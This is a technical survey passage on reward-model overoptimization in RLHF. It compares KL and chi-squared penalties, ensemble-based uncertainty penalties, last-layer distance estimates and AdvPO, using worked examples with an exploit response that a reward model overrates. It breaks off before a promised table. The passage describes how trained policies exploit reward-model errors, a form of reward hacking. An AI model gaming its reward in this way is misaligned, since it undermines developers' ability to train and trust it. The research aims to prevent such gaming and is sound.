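Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact formula for the harm that errors do under a KL penalty. Take two policies that are optimal for the same β, one for the true reward and the other for the reward model's score. The second policy is the first with each response's probability multiplied by exp(e/β) and then rescaled. Their Proposition 3, in a slightly rearranged form, gives the second policy's loss of true reward as

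−Cov(r*, exp(e/β) / E[exp(e/β)])

where the covariance and the average are over responses from the first policy.

Raising β shrinks the factor exp(e/β) on an overrated response, but it also shrinks the factors on real improvements. Some errors are harmless, because an equal error on every response to a prompt cancels out, and errors independent of the true reward have zero covariance with it. The loss comes from overrating bad responses more than good ones, the kind of dependence Kwa and colleagues suspect.

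The loss can never exceed the gap between the best and worst true rewards. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe it as growing exponentially with the error and with 1/β, which is true of the weights but not of the loss. The formula also assumes exact optimization, which real training doesn't achieve. In their experiments on summarization and safety, PPO and two other training methods fell well short of the highest score possible at each KL divergence, while best-of-n sampling came close to it.

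### Chi-squared divergence and single-policy coverage

The pessimism guarantee from offline reinforcement learning requires the data to cover only the best policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that a limit on chi-squared divergence can give a guarantee of this kind and that a limit on KL divergence can't. They measure coverage by C(π) = E_π[π/π₀], which equals 1 + χ² and is lower when coverage is better. The change-of-measure bound is then ε√C(π), and for any β above zero,

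ε√C(π) ≤ β · C(π) + ε²/(4β)

because the right side minus the left is a perfect square. So if training subtracts β · C(π) from a policy's average score, the result exceeds the true reward by at most ε²/(4β), whatever the policy. The three-step argument for pessimism then works with this penalty on the whole policy in place of a penalty on each response. With the best choice of β, the result is

E_π*[r*] − E_π̂[r*] ≤ 2ε√C(π*)

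Huang and colleagues prove a theorem of the same form for preference data. The term that takes the place of ε shrinks as 1/√n with the number of comparisons n and grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The best β depends on C(π*), which developers don't know. If they set β without it, the loss grows in proportion to C(π*) rather than to its square root.

KL divergence can't replace C(π) in this argument because a policy can have a low KL divergence and a very large C(π). When scores lie between 0 and R, a KL penalty lets the policy multiply a response's probability by as much as exp(R/β). A chi-squared penalty limits the factor to roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000 under the KL penalty and about 11 under the chi-squared penalty.

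Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible answers to one prompt. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons between answers that the reference policy wrote:

- A safe answer has a true reward of 0.5 and makes up half of the reference policy's output.
- Two rare answers, each with a probability of one in 20,000, have true rewards of 1 and 0.
- A fourth answer, with a true reward of 0, makes up the rest.

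About one time in seven, neither rare answer appears in the data, and the reward model may then swap their scores. If it does, the KL-penalized policy with β = 0.05 gives the worthless rare answer 69% of the time. Chi-squared preference optimization, the method Huang and colleagues propose, combines both penalties and would give that answer about one time in 2,000 with the same β. A larger β would make the KL penalty work in this small case, but Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate case in which it fails for every β.

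Chi-squared preference optimization changes one line of direct preference optimization, the standard method for training a policy directly on comparisons. It keeps a KL term because the derivation requires every response to retain some probability.

The method needs no uncertainty estimate because it assumes the reference policy wrote all the labelled responses. In that case, a response that is rare under the reference policy is also rare in the data, so the ratio π/π₀ can stand in for uncertainty. The ratio is a worse substitute when other models wrote the labelled responses. It also ignores similarity between responses, so an unusual wording of a well-tested answer gets the same penalty as an equally unusual exploit.

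### Pessimism from comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, do take similarity into account. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, θ* · φ(x, y), where φ might come from the last layer of a language model. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit the weights, θ̂, to the comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.
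2. Compute a matrix Σ, the average of (φ₁ − φ₀)(φ₁ − φ₀)ᵀ over the compared pairs. It records the directions in which the two responses differed.
3. Form the set of all θ for which (θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂) ≤ f², where λ is a small constant. The radius f is large enough for the set to contain θ* with high probability.
4. Give each policy the lowest average reward that any θ in the set assigns to it, and choose the policy for which this value is highest.

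The minimum in the last step has a formula. If m is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus a fixed vector v, the minimum is

θ̂ᵀm − f · √(mᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹m)

The second term, an uncertainty penalty, is small when the comparisons varied in the direction of m, even if the reference policy almost never writes responses in that direction. The chosen policy's loss is at most a constant times the best policy's penalty, and this bound shrinks as √(d/n) for a suitable λ and good coverage.

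The penalty includes the vector v because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. Suppose two responses have the features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them reveals only the weight on the second feature. Without v, the penalty on each response grows without limit as λ approaches zero, even though the unknown weight can't affect which response is better because both have the same first feature. Setting v to one of the two feature vectors prevents this. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

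Zhu and colleagues also give a problem with four actions in which a policy that picks the action with the highest estimated reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1, no matter how many comparisons it learns from. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The failing policy has no KL limit either, so this result supports pessimism only as an improvement on no restraint at all. Zhu and colleagues see the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy as an approximate form of pessimism, and say their analysis gives a reason for using it. Huang and colleagues disagree, because their examples show that a KL penalty doesn't give the guarantee that pessimism gives.

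The method's main weakness is its assumption that the features φ capture everything the true reward depends on. If they don't, the set in step 3 may not contain the true reward, however much data there is. The radius f also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, because comparisons of very unequal responses carry little information. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network.

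### Combining the two

Developers can use both by subtracting u from the score and then solving the usual KL-penalized problem. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) analyse this combination in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*. They judge a policy by its true reward minus β · KL, so moving away from the reference policy counts against it even if its true reward stays the same. Halving the loss by this measure takes about twice as much data, rather than the four times as much required at the usual rate. Earlier proofs of the faster rate needed data that covered all policies, but with the uncertainty penalty the data only has to cover the best one.

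The proof bounds the loss by 1/β times the average squared error under some policy between the learned policy and the best one. Without u, that policy could be almost anywhere. If u keeps the penalized score from ever exceeding the true reward, the average squared error is highest at the best policy, so only the best policy needs coverage.

Zhao and colleagues also find that a chi-squared penalty gives the faster rate with no uncertainty penalty and no coverage condition. This is less impressive than it sounds because the policy is also judged by a different measure, true reward minus a chi-squared penalty, and the best policy by that measure stays close to the reference policy.

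*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) compares the rates when rewards lie between 0 and 1. An earlier bound for a KL penalty alone contains the factor exp(1/β). Adding a penalty that shrinks as an action is tried more often replaces that factor with the largest ratio of the best policy's probability for an action to the reference policy's. That ratio never exceeds exp(1/β) and may be close to 1. Ji and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on their bound by more than logarithmic factors. No such proof exists for the earlier bound, so a KL penalty alone may perform better than that bound guarantees.

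### A worked example

Consider a prompt with three possible responses. The standard deviation measures the reward model's uncertainty about each score.

| Response | Reference probability | Mean score | Standard deviation | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.09 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| C | 0.01 | 6 | 2.5 | −2 |

B is a real improvement and C is an exploit. Let u be half the variance, which is 0 for A, 0.02 for B and 3.125 for C. The following policies solve the KL-penalized problem exactly, with a chi-squared penalty for comparison.

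| Policy | A | B | C | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.72 | −1.20 | 2.84 |
| KL penalty, β ≈ 1.8 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.49 |
| KL penalty, β ≈ 4.5 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| KL penalty, β = 1, with u | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Chi-squared penalty, without u | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

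With β = 1 and no uncertainty penalty, the policy produces the exploit 72% of the time. Subtracting u raises the true reward from −1.20 to 0.55. Part of this improvement comes from the policy moving less, but a KL penalty alone at the same divergence gives only −0.02. The best true reward a KL penalty alone can reach is 0.19, at a β of about 4.5. This is barely above the reference policy's 0.16, because any β that allows movement towards B allows more movement towards C.

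The chi-squared penalty does almost as well as u without any estimate of uncertainty, because the uncertain response in this example is also the rarest. If we add a fourth response, D, with C's reference probability and mean score but no uncertainty and a true reward of 6, the KL and chi-squared penalties both give C and D equal probabilities at every setting, because neither penalty depends on how much evidence supports a score. With u and β = 1, D is about 23 times as likely as C.

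The example assumes that the standard deviations are informative, which favors the uncertainty penalty. Even so, C's score is 8 points too high and its penalty is only 3.125, so the condition for the pessimism guarantee fails. The penalized policy produces C ten times as often as the reference policy does.

### What the KL limit protects

A KL limit doesn't depend on an estimate of the reward model's errors, so it still limits drift when the reward model is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. In the example with three responses, C still has the highest score after the uncertainty penalty, at 2.875 compared with 1.98 for B. Without the KL term, the policy would produce C every time and get a true reward of −2.

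The KL term also preserves variety. Maximizing r − u alone puts all the probability on the top-scoring response to each prompt. With a KL penalty, every response that the reference policy can produce keeps some probability, and two responses with equal r − u keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy.

The reference policy also has abilities that the reward model doesn't score. It writes fluently and may be able to translate or program, even though the comparisons covered only summaries. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe KL divergence as a proxy for how much of this general capability survives training. A KL budget protects it only loosely, but the protection doesn't depend on the reward model. If the reference policy writes garbled text one time in a million, a policy within 1 nat of it does so less than 10% of the time. An uncertainty penalty offers no comparable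 protection, because the reward model's uncertainty can be low even when its score ignores fluency.

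## Penalties computed from an ensemble of reward models

An ordinary reward model gives a score with no measure of uncertainty, so developers often train several reward models for the same task. If the models' scores for a response differ widely, some of them must be wrong, and developers can lower the reward for that response during training.

### Making the members differ

Coste and colleagues start every member of the ensemble from the same pretrained language model. They replace its output layer with a new one that produces a single number, then train the resulting model on the comparisons. All members get the same data and settings but a different random seed, which determines the starting weights of the new layer and the order of the data. They usually train five members.

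In an earlier paper, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) also varied the data between ensemble members. For each member, they counted each comparison either twice or not at all, with equal probability. This made no significant difference to the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Coste and colleagues train every member on all the data, because reward models trained on less of it do worse.

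Gleave and Irving suspected that ensemble members fine-tuned from one pretrained model are too alike. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore varied the pretraining as well. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models with different starting weights and different samples of text, then fine-tuned each into five reward models per task. They could then build an ensemble from either five pretraining runs or five fine-tunings of a single run. On held-out comparisons, the 25 reward models for a given task and size were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries or dialogue responses was best.

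### Why scores need a common zero

Because Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt, each member of an ensemble may have a different constant C(x) added to all its scores for prompt x. The constant doesn't change how a single reward model compares responses to that prompt, but it can make scores from different models misleading to compare.

Suppose two ensemble members score two responses, A and B, to one prompt. The first slightly prefers A, and the second more strongly prefers B. The last two columns show each member's scores after shifting them to average zero.

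| | A, raw | B, raw | A, centered | B, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second member | 10 | 12 | −1 | 1 |
| Mean | 5.5 | 6 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Variance | 20.25 | 36 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The mean favors B by half a point whether or not the scores are centered. The minimum of the raw scores always comes from the first member, so the second has no influence and the minimum favors A, but after centering it favors B. The raw variances would also penalize B much more than A, although the centered scores differ equally for both.

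Eisenstein and colleagues fix the zero point of the scores during training by adding a small multiple of (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))² to the loss, which pushes each pair of scores towards an average of zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, uses the same term and calls it crucial but often overlooked, since standard deviations can be needlessly large without it. However, for ensembles of small output networks on a shared language model, the paper's own search over settings left the term out for three of the ten base models.

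In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) center the scores explicitly. They train each member on a separate part of the data. For each prompt, they subtract the member's average score on the responses in the other parts before taking the minimum. This requires the prompt to occur in those other parts, which is easier to arrange in the finite setting of their theorem than with new prompts from users.

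A spread in the scores for a single response is therefore hard to interpret. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, and got widely varying scores for one short, correct answer about who created Superman. Free constants could explain some or all of that spread. But adding a constant to all of a model's scores doesn't change which response ranks first, so free constants can't explain why Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models ranked different responses first for the same prompt.

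### Four ways to combine the scores

Let R₁, …, R_k be the members' scores for one response, after centering. Their mean is μ, and their variance σ² is the average of (Rᵢ − μ)². Four rules are in common use:

- mean: μ
- minimum: the lowest Rᵢ
- mean minus variance: μ − λσ², where developers choose λ
- mean minus standard deviation: μ − σ

Taking the mean of the ensemble's rewards reduces some errors but doesn't penalize uncertainty. If one of five models overrates a response by 10 points and the other four are right, the mean is still 2 points too high.

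The minimum would ignore that mistake. It is safe on one premise, which Coste and colleagues state: at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. This has to hold for every response the policy might produce, though the member that gets it right can change from one response to the next. The minimum then never exceeds the true reward, and the argument from offline reinforcement learning gives

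E_π*[r*] − E_π̂[r*] ≤ E_π*[r* − min Rᵢ]

where π̂ maximizes the average minimum and π* is the best policy. So the loss is at most the amount by which the lowest score underrates the best policy's responses.

Adding members to the ensemble can make it more likely that at least one doesn't overrate a response, but it can also lower the minimum, which makes the bound worse. Suppose each of five members has an even chance of overrating a response. If their errors are independent, all five overrate it about 3% of the time. If their errors are identical, all five overrate it half the time, and a sixth member won't help. Barla and colleagues therefore train the members on separate parts of the data, which makes the members' sampling errors independent. Their guarantee requires the data to cover only the best policy, and the best ensemble size in their analysis is the smallest one that still ensures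 pessimism. However, each member learns from only a fraction of the comparisons, and separate data can't protect against a bias that all the labellers share.

Taking the minimum score across the ensemble is more pessimistic than the method Zhu and colleagues analysed. They look for a single reward function that gives the whole policy a low average. With the ensemble minimum, the lowest score for each response can come from a different member, so the policy's average is at least as low as it would be under any single member.

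The other two rules, mean minus standard deviation and mean minus variance, use every member's score. Mean minus standard deviation is close to the minimum in a small ensemble, since the lowest of five normally distributed scores is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. Doubling all the scores doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so with mean minus variance, a penalty weight λ that suits one set of reward models may be far too large or small for another. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between most of these rules in practice, though the minimum was generally the worst.

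Banerjee and colleagues leave the score unchanged and multiply the KL term for each response by that response's variance, so moving towards an uncertain response is penalized more. This is close to a limit that tightens where there is little evidence. But the solution they give makes the policy proportional to π₀ · exp(μ/(βσ²)), which depends on where the score scale has its zero. If a response has a negative score, raising its variance raises its weight. An exact solution subtracts a constant for each prompt from μ before dividing by the variance, which removes the dependence on the zero point.

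### Deriving a penalty from an adversary

None of these rules comes with a reason for its particular form. Hahami and colleagues derive three of them from one formula.

They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a probability distribution p over its possible values. In an ensemble of k members, p gives each member's score a probability of 1/k. An imaginary adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q to make the average reward low, but has to pay β for each nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

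r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }

To find it, let C = E_p[exp(−r/β)], and let Q* be the distribution p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C. Writing out KL(Q ‖ Q*) and rearranging gives, for every Q,

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log C

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*. So the adversary does best by choosing Q*, and the result is

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

A policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β), which favors high rewards. The adversary's solution has the same form but the opposite sign, so it favors low rewards by multiplying the probability of each possible reward by exp(−r/β).

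For large β, the formula expands into a series:

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

where κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when a few scores lie far below the rest. As β grows, every term after the first shrinks to zero and r̃ becomes the mean. An adversary who has to pay that much leaves the beliefs alone.

As β approaches zero, r̃ approaches the lowest score among the k members, because the penalty on distortion nearly vanishes and the adversary puts all the probability on the worst case. If m members share the lowest score, r̃ lies between that score and the score plus β · log(k/m), and these bounds converge as β shrinks.

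If p is a normal distribution, every term after the second is exactly zero, which leaves

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

This is the mean-minus-variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). In the earlier worked example, β was 1, which gives the half-variance penalty. The derivation does not produce a mean-minus-standard-deviation rule.

### Ten members, two of them low

Suppose eight of the ten reward models in an ensemble give a response a score of 4 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 2.8 and the variance is 5.76. An exploit might produce scores like these if most of the models wrongly gave it a high score. Hahami and colleagues use a similar case to illustrate their formula.

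| β | Exact formula | Variance rule, λ = 1/(2β) | Adversary's probability for −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.48 | 2.51 | 31% |
| 1 | −0.40 | −0.08 | 99% |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −8.72 | over 99.9% |

With β = 10, the adversary raises the probability of the low score from 20% to 31%, and the two rules give nearly the same result. With β = 1, the adversary cuts the average to −1.94, and adding the distortion penalty of 1.54 gives −0.40. The variance rule is now a little too lenient because it doesn't account for the outlying scores all being low.

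With β = 0.25, the variance rule gives −8.72, although no member scored the response below −2. Unlike the exact formula, the variance rule can fall below the lowest score because it assumes a normal distribution, which gives some probability to extremely low rewards. Adding more terms of the series doesn't fix this, because in this example the series converges only for β above about 1.75. With β = 1, including the third term gives −3.54, which is also below every member's score.

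The variance rule can also lower a response's reward when a member's score rises. With β = 1, if the eight high scores rise from 4 to 5 and the two low ones stay the same, the reward falls from −0.08 to −0.32. This happens whenever a score that is already more than β above the mean goes up. Under the exact formula, the reward always rises when a member's score rises.

Coste and colleagues compute the variance by dividing by k, as here. Hahami and colleagues divide by k − 1, which gives a variance of 6.4 instead of 5.76 and changes −8.72 to −10.

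### The same mathematics can reward uncertainty

Hahami and colleagues also give a Bayesian derivation, and it leads to the opposite conclusion. It imagines an event, "this response is optimal", with probability exp(r/β), after shifting rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. Averaging over the uncertain reward and applying Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, gives a policy proportional to π₀ · E_p[exp(r/β)]. The matching reward is

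r̃ = +β log E_p[exp(r/β)]

This value is never below the mean. For a normal distribution it equals μ + σ²/(2β), so uncertainty adds a bonus equal to the penalty in the other derivation. In the ten-member example with β = 1, the value for the response is 3.78.

The two formulas and the mean differ in how they combine the members' scores. With β = 1, a score of 4 from one member would by itself multiply the response's probability by 54.6, and a score of −2 would multiply it by 0.14, before rescaling. The Bayesian formula takes the ordinary average of the ten factors, 43.7. The mean score corresponds to their geometric mean, 16.4. The adversary's formula corresponds to their harmonic mean, 0.67, which depends mostly on the smallest factors.

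Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself justify a penalty. A developer who trusted p completely and wanted to maximize the average true reward minus the usual KL penalty would use the plain mean, because that objective depends on the reward only through its average. If the developer could collect more labels, they would even have a reason to seek out uncertain responses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for choosing which comparisons to label, computes upper and lower bounds on the reward by adding and subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation.

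The penalty needs some other justification. One is the offline guarantee, which holds if the penalty covers the errors. Another is distrust of p, because an ensemble's scores are not a carefully formed belief about the true reward, and training searches for responses that the ensemble overrates. Hahami and colleagues choose the adversary for a reason of this second kind, to reduce reward hacking. Their formula gives how a given amount of pessimism should depend on the distribution of scores, but not how much pessimism is right.

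### One β or two

The formula λ = 1/(2β) removes the need to tune λ separately only if β has the same value in the policy's objective and the adversary's problem. It weights the penalty for moving away from the reference policy in the first, and the penalty for distorting beliefs about the reward in the second. Hahami and colleagues set the two weights equal for simplicity and say that they need not be. If the adversary's weight is c times the policy's, then λ = 1/(2cβ), and developers have to choose c instead of λ.

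Setting c to 1 solves the problem of scale, since doubling the scores and β together doubles the penalized reward. It also makes the uncertainty penalty heavier when the KL limit is looser, which is roughly what a developer wants when using the penalty to replace the limit. But the effect is strong, because the policy depends on r̃/β, in which the variance term is σ²/(2β²). Halving β therefore doubles the influence of the mean score and quadruples that of the variance.

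The variance rule can give absurd rewards at the values of β people use in practice. Coste and colleagues ran PPO with β = 0.01 and λ = 0.1. Matching the variance penalty to the KL penalty would require λ = 50, five hundred times larger. In the ten-member example, the variance rule would then give the response a reward of −285, while the exact formula gives −1.98. With a β that small, the choice is between a reward close to the ensemble's minimum and a λ set by hand.

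### Five members measure variance badly

For normally distributed scores, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from k ensemble members is √(2/(k − 1)). That is 71% for five members and 47% for ten, and reducing it to 10% takes about 200.

These errors don't average out over training, because the policy moves towards responses whose penalties happen to be too small. With five members, about 9% of variance estimates are below a quarter of the correct value. A policy that can choose among many bad responses will find some on which the five members agree by chance.

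The exact formula is no easier to estimate. When β is small, the estimate is very sensitive to a single low score, and estimates from a small sample are too high on average, so they aren't pessimistic enough. Hahami and colleagues therefore recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles. That is reasonable when β is large compared with the spread of the scores, but in their illustration the rule gives a value below every member's score when β is small.

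### Does the spread match the error?

Adding members to the ensemble would measure more accurately how much reward models of this kind disagree, but the penalty requires an estimate of how large their errors are. An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if errors are as large as it predicts, and *Calibrated Uncertainty for Molecular Property Prediction* (2021) points out that nothing in an ensemble's training makes its variance match its errors.

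The spread of an ensemble's predictions is often too small. In an early test with five networks, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) found that intervals meant to contain 80% of outcomes contained only 20%. Part of that shortfall is expected, because the outcomes include random noise that disagreement between networks isn't meant to capture.

The evidence suggests that disagreement among reward models is an informative but weak signal of error. Gleave and Irving trained ensembles on labels from a known model, so they could measure the error in each predicted preference. The rank correlation between variance and error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) measured the variance of five members' predicted preference probabilities on 37,614 pairs of responses. These probabilities depend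 only on score differences, so the arbitrary constant in each member's scores doesn't affect them. The variance averaged 0.0100 on pairs where the ensemble contradicted a synthetic judge and 0.0057 where it agreed. The corresponding standard deviations are about 0.10 and 0.075, a small gap on which to base a penalty.

*RewardUQ* reports better results. It forms upper and lower bounds on each preference probability and measures how far the observed frequencies fall outside them. The average violation was typically below 0.04, though it rose sharply for one kind of ensemble built on a 32-billion-parameter model. The measure only detects bounds that are too narrow, so an ensemble that gave every probability a range from 0 to 1 would get a perfect result. *RewardUQ* tested the bounds on a fixed benchmark, not during policy training, when responses move away from the labelled data.

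If the variance ranks responses correctly but has the wrong size, developers can rescale it. The molecular study fits an increasing function from variance to squared error on held-out data, which corrects the sizes and keeps the order. Tuning λ by hand is a cruder way to rescale the variance, and Hahami and colleagues suggest that it may have compensated for poor calibration in earlier work. For example, if the ensemble's standard deviation is half what it should be, its variance is a quarter of what it should be, so λ has to be four times as large. Developers can't make this correction if they fix λ at 1/(2β).

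Rescaling is harder for reward models than for molecules, because nobody observes the true reward of a response, only which of two responses people prefer. The held-out comparisons also come from the labelled data, while the penalty matters most on responses unlike those in that data. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to understate uncertainty far from their training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same way.

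Outside language models, *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) tested ensembles that predict how objects move, with all members using the same fixed features. Unfamiliar actions made the physical error 2.6 times as large after ten steps, but disagreement only 1.2 times as large. By step 50, the members disagreed less about the unfamiliar actions than about the familiar ones. A penalty proportional to disagreement would then be smaller for the unfamiliar actions, whatever constant λ is used.

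## Uncertainty estimates without a full ensemble

Every member of an ensemble has to stay in memory while the policy trains and has to score every response. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* that this makes it harder to use a large reward model, although larger ones are usually better. If five models share a fixed amount of memory, each can be only a fifth as large as a single model could be. Members can instead share one network and differ only in small added components, which saves memory, but each version still has to process every response.

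Researchers have looked for uncertainty estimates that need only one reward model. Some measure how far a response lies from the training data. Others measure how much the model's weights could change and still fit the comparisons in that data, or how much people disagree about a response.

To limit drift, the uncertainty estimate should be distance-aware, meaning that it rises as responses move away from the labelled data. It has to rise even where the reward score shows no sign of a problem, such as when a reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores past the length of any labelled answer.

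### Distance in the last layer

An ordinary reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of d numbers, the feature vector e, and its last layer multiplies these by learned weights φ̂ to get a score. Zhang and colleagues argue that the features generalize well, because they come from pretraining on a huge amount of text, while the last layer's weights depend entirely on the comparisons. They therefore look for uncertainty in those weights:

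1. Run the trained reward model on all the labelled responses and collect their feature vectors.
2. Compute M, the sum of eeᵀ over those responses plus λ times the identity matrix, and invert it once.
3. Give each new response the uncertainty u = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where b sets the overall size.

Suppose there are two features, λ is 1, and 400 labelled responses have the features (1, 0) while four have (0, 1). A new response with features (1, 0) gets an uncertainty of 0.05b, and one with (0, 1) gets 0.45b. The third step takes about d² multiplications, far fewer than running another reward model would take.

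Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the reward model's error is with high probability at most u plus a constant. This theory gives the form of the penalty but not its size, and in their experiments they chose b² from four values by watching training runs.

The matrix M is also flawed because it sums over individual responses, although comparisons reveal only differences between responses. Suppose some pairs contain two formal answers and the rest contain two casual ones. No pair compares formal with casual, but M still counts every response as evidence about formality, so u is small. The matrix that Zhu and colleagues built from feature differences would show that this comparison is missing.

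Even with the right matrix, the penalty can be too small to offset an extrapolated score. In the example above, with φ̂ = (1, 0), suppose a response has the features (t, 0). Each unit increase in t raises the score by 1 and the penalty by only 0.05b. If b is below 20, the most extreme response always gets the highest penalized score. The uncertainty estimate is distance-aware, but the formula assumes that the score is linear in the features, so it treats 400 examples near t = 1 as good evidence about t = 50.

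### AdvPO: one penalty for the whole policy

Zhang and colleagues' training method, adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), doesn't subtract u from each score. An imaginary adversary picks last-layer weights φ from the set where (φ − φ̂)ᵀM(φ − φ̂) ≤ b². It picks those that most reduce the policy's lead over a set of reference responses, which in the experiments were answers that people had preferred. If g is the policy's average feature vector minus that of the reference responses, the policy's lead in the worst case is

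gᵀφ̂ − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

This has the same form as the pessimistic value that Zhu and colleagues derived, with M in place of their matrix. To train on it, AdvPO lowers the score of each response by

b · eᵀM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

A response receives a large penalty if it pushes the policy further in a poorly covered direction in which the policy has already moved, and a bonus if it pulls the policy back.

Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO's penalty, which is computed on the average over responses, is never more pessimistic than penalizing each response separately. Suppose half the policy's responses differ from the reference responses by +1 along an uncertain feature and half by −1. Any error in that feature's weight cancels in the average, and so does AdvPO's penalty, whereas separate penalties would apply in full to both halves. The cancellation is justified only if the reward is linear in the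 features. Otherwise, an unrelated change on poetry prompts might cancel the penalty for an exploit on medical prompts without reducing the harm.

### How well AdvPO worked

Zhang and colleagues first tested the estimate, u, with a gold reward model of 13 billion parameters and a trained one of 7 billion, on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. As PPO widened the gap between the two models' scores, u rose on both tasks. They compared u with the variance of three 3-billion-parameter models, an ensemble of roughly the same total size. On summaries, that variance didn't rise steadily with the gap, and neither did the variance of five models. Without a KL penalty, AdvPO kept the gold score high and the KL divergence small, while PPO's gold score fell. So the uncertainty penalty can limit drift on its own, at least in this setting.

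They also tried a Gaussian process, which treats a response as uncertain when its features are far from those of 2,000 sampled training responses. Its uncertainty estimate depends more strictly on distance, because a linear trend in the score doesn't reduce it. On dialogue, it worked about as well. On summaries, the estimate rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when the reward model still agreed with the gold model, so a penalty based on it would have discouraged real improvement.

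They then trained reward models on human preferences. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people voted when its verdicts were inconsistent or it called a tie. The table gives AdvPO's wins and losses in percent, with ties left out.

| Opponent | Dialogue (200 prompts) | Summaries (100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31–20 | 75–18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5–25 | 55–39 |
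| PPO with u subtracted from each score | 36–24.5 | 67–30 |
| PPO with a penalty from three 3B models | 43–30.5 | 77–20 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5–30.5 | 74–17 |

The reference responses account for much of the gain on summaries, since AdvPO without them lost heavily to the full method. The second row is therefore the fairest test of the uncertainty penalty, because both sides used reference responses. AdvPO led there by 1.9 standard errors on dialogue and 1.7 on summaries, which is encouraging but not conclusive. In the third row, only AdvPO had reference responses, so we can't tell whether one penalty for the whole policy is better than separate ones. Subtracting u from each score beat the penalty from three 3B models by 39.5 to 31 on dialogue and 64 to 26 on summaries. All these runs used the same KL weight of 0.05, so they don't show whether a better KL budget would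 have done as well.

### Distance after compression

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) changes the features before measuring distance. Its reward model compresses each response into a short code, drawn from a normal distribution, and computes the score from the code alone. Training combines the usual Bradley–Terry loss with a penalty on code distributions that differ from a standard normal. This technique, called an information bottleneck, pushes the model to drop information that doesn't help predict preferences.

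To measure drift, they collect codes for the reference policy's responses and compute the mean μ and covariance Σ. A new response with code s has the Mahalanobis distance

D = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ))

which counts in standard deviations. If one part of the code usually varies by 1 and another by 0.1, a shift of 0.5 contributes 0.5 in the first case and 5 in the second. Policy training then maximizes r − γD, where γ is a constant.

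The method measures distance from the reference policy's responses, not from the labelled ones. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore wouldn't reduce the distance unless it changed how the model encodes responses. This makes the method closer to a KL budget than to an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but it can ignore changes that have nothing to do with preference. The rare, harmless greeting that uses up so much of a KL budget would add no penalty here if the model's encoding left it out.

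That makes it a useful test of whether the shape of the limit matters. Miao and colleagues trained policies against the same kind of reward model with either their penalty or a KL penalty, and GPT-4 compared the responses. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that their penalty won and lost.

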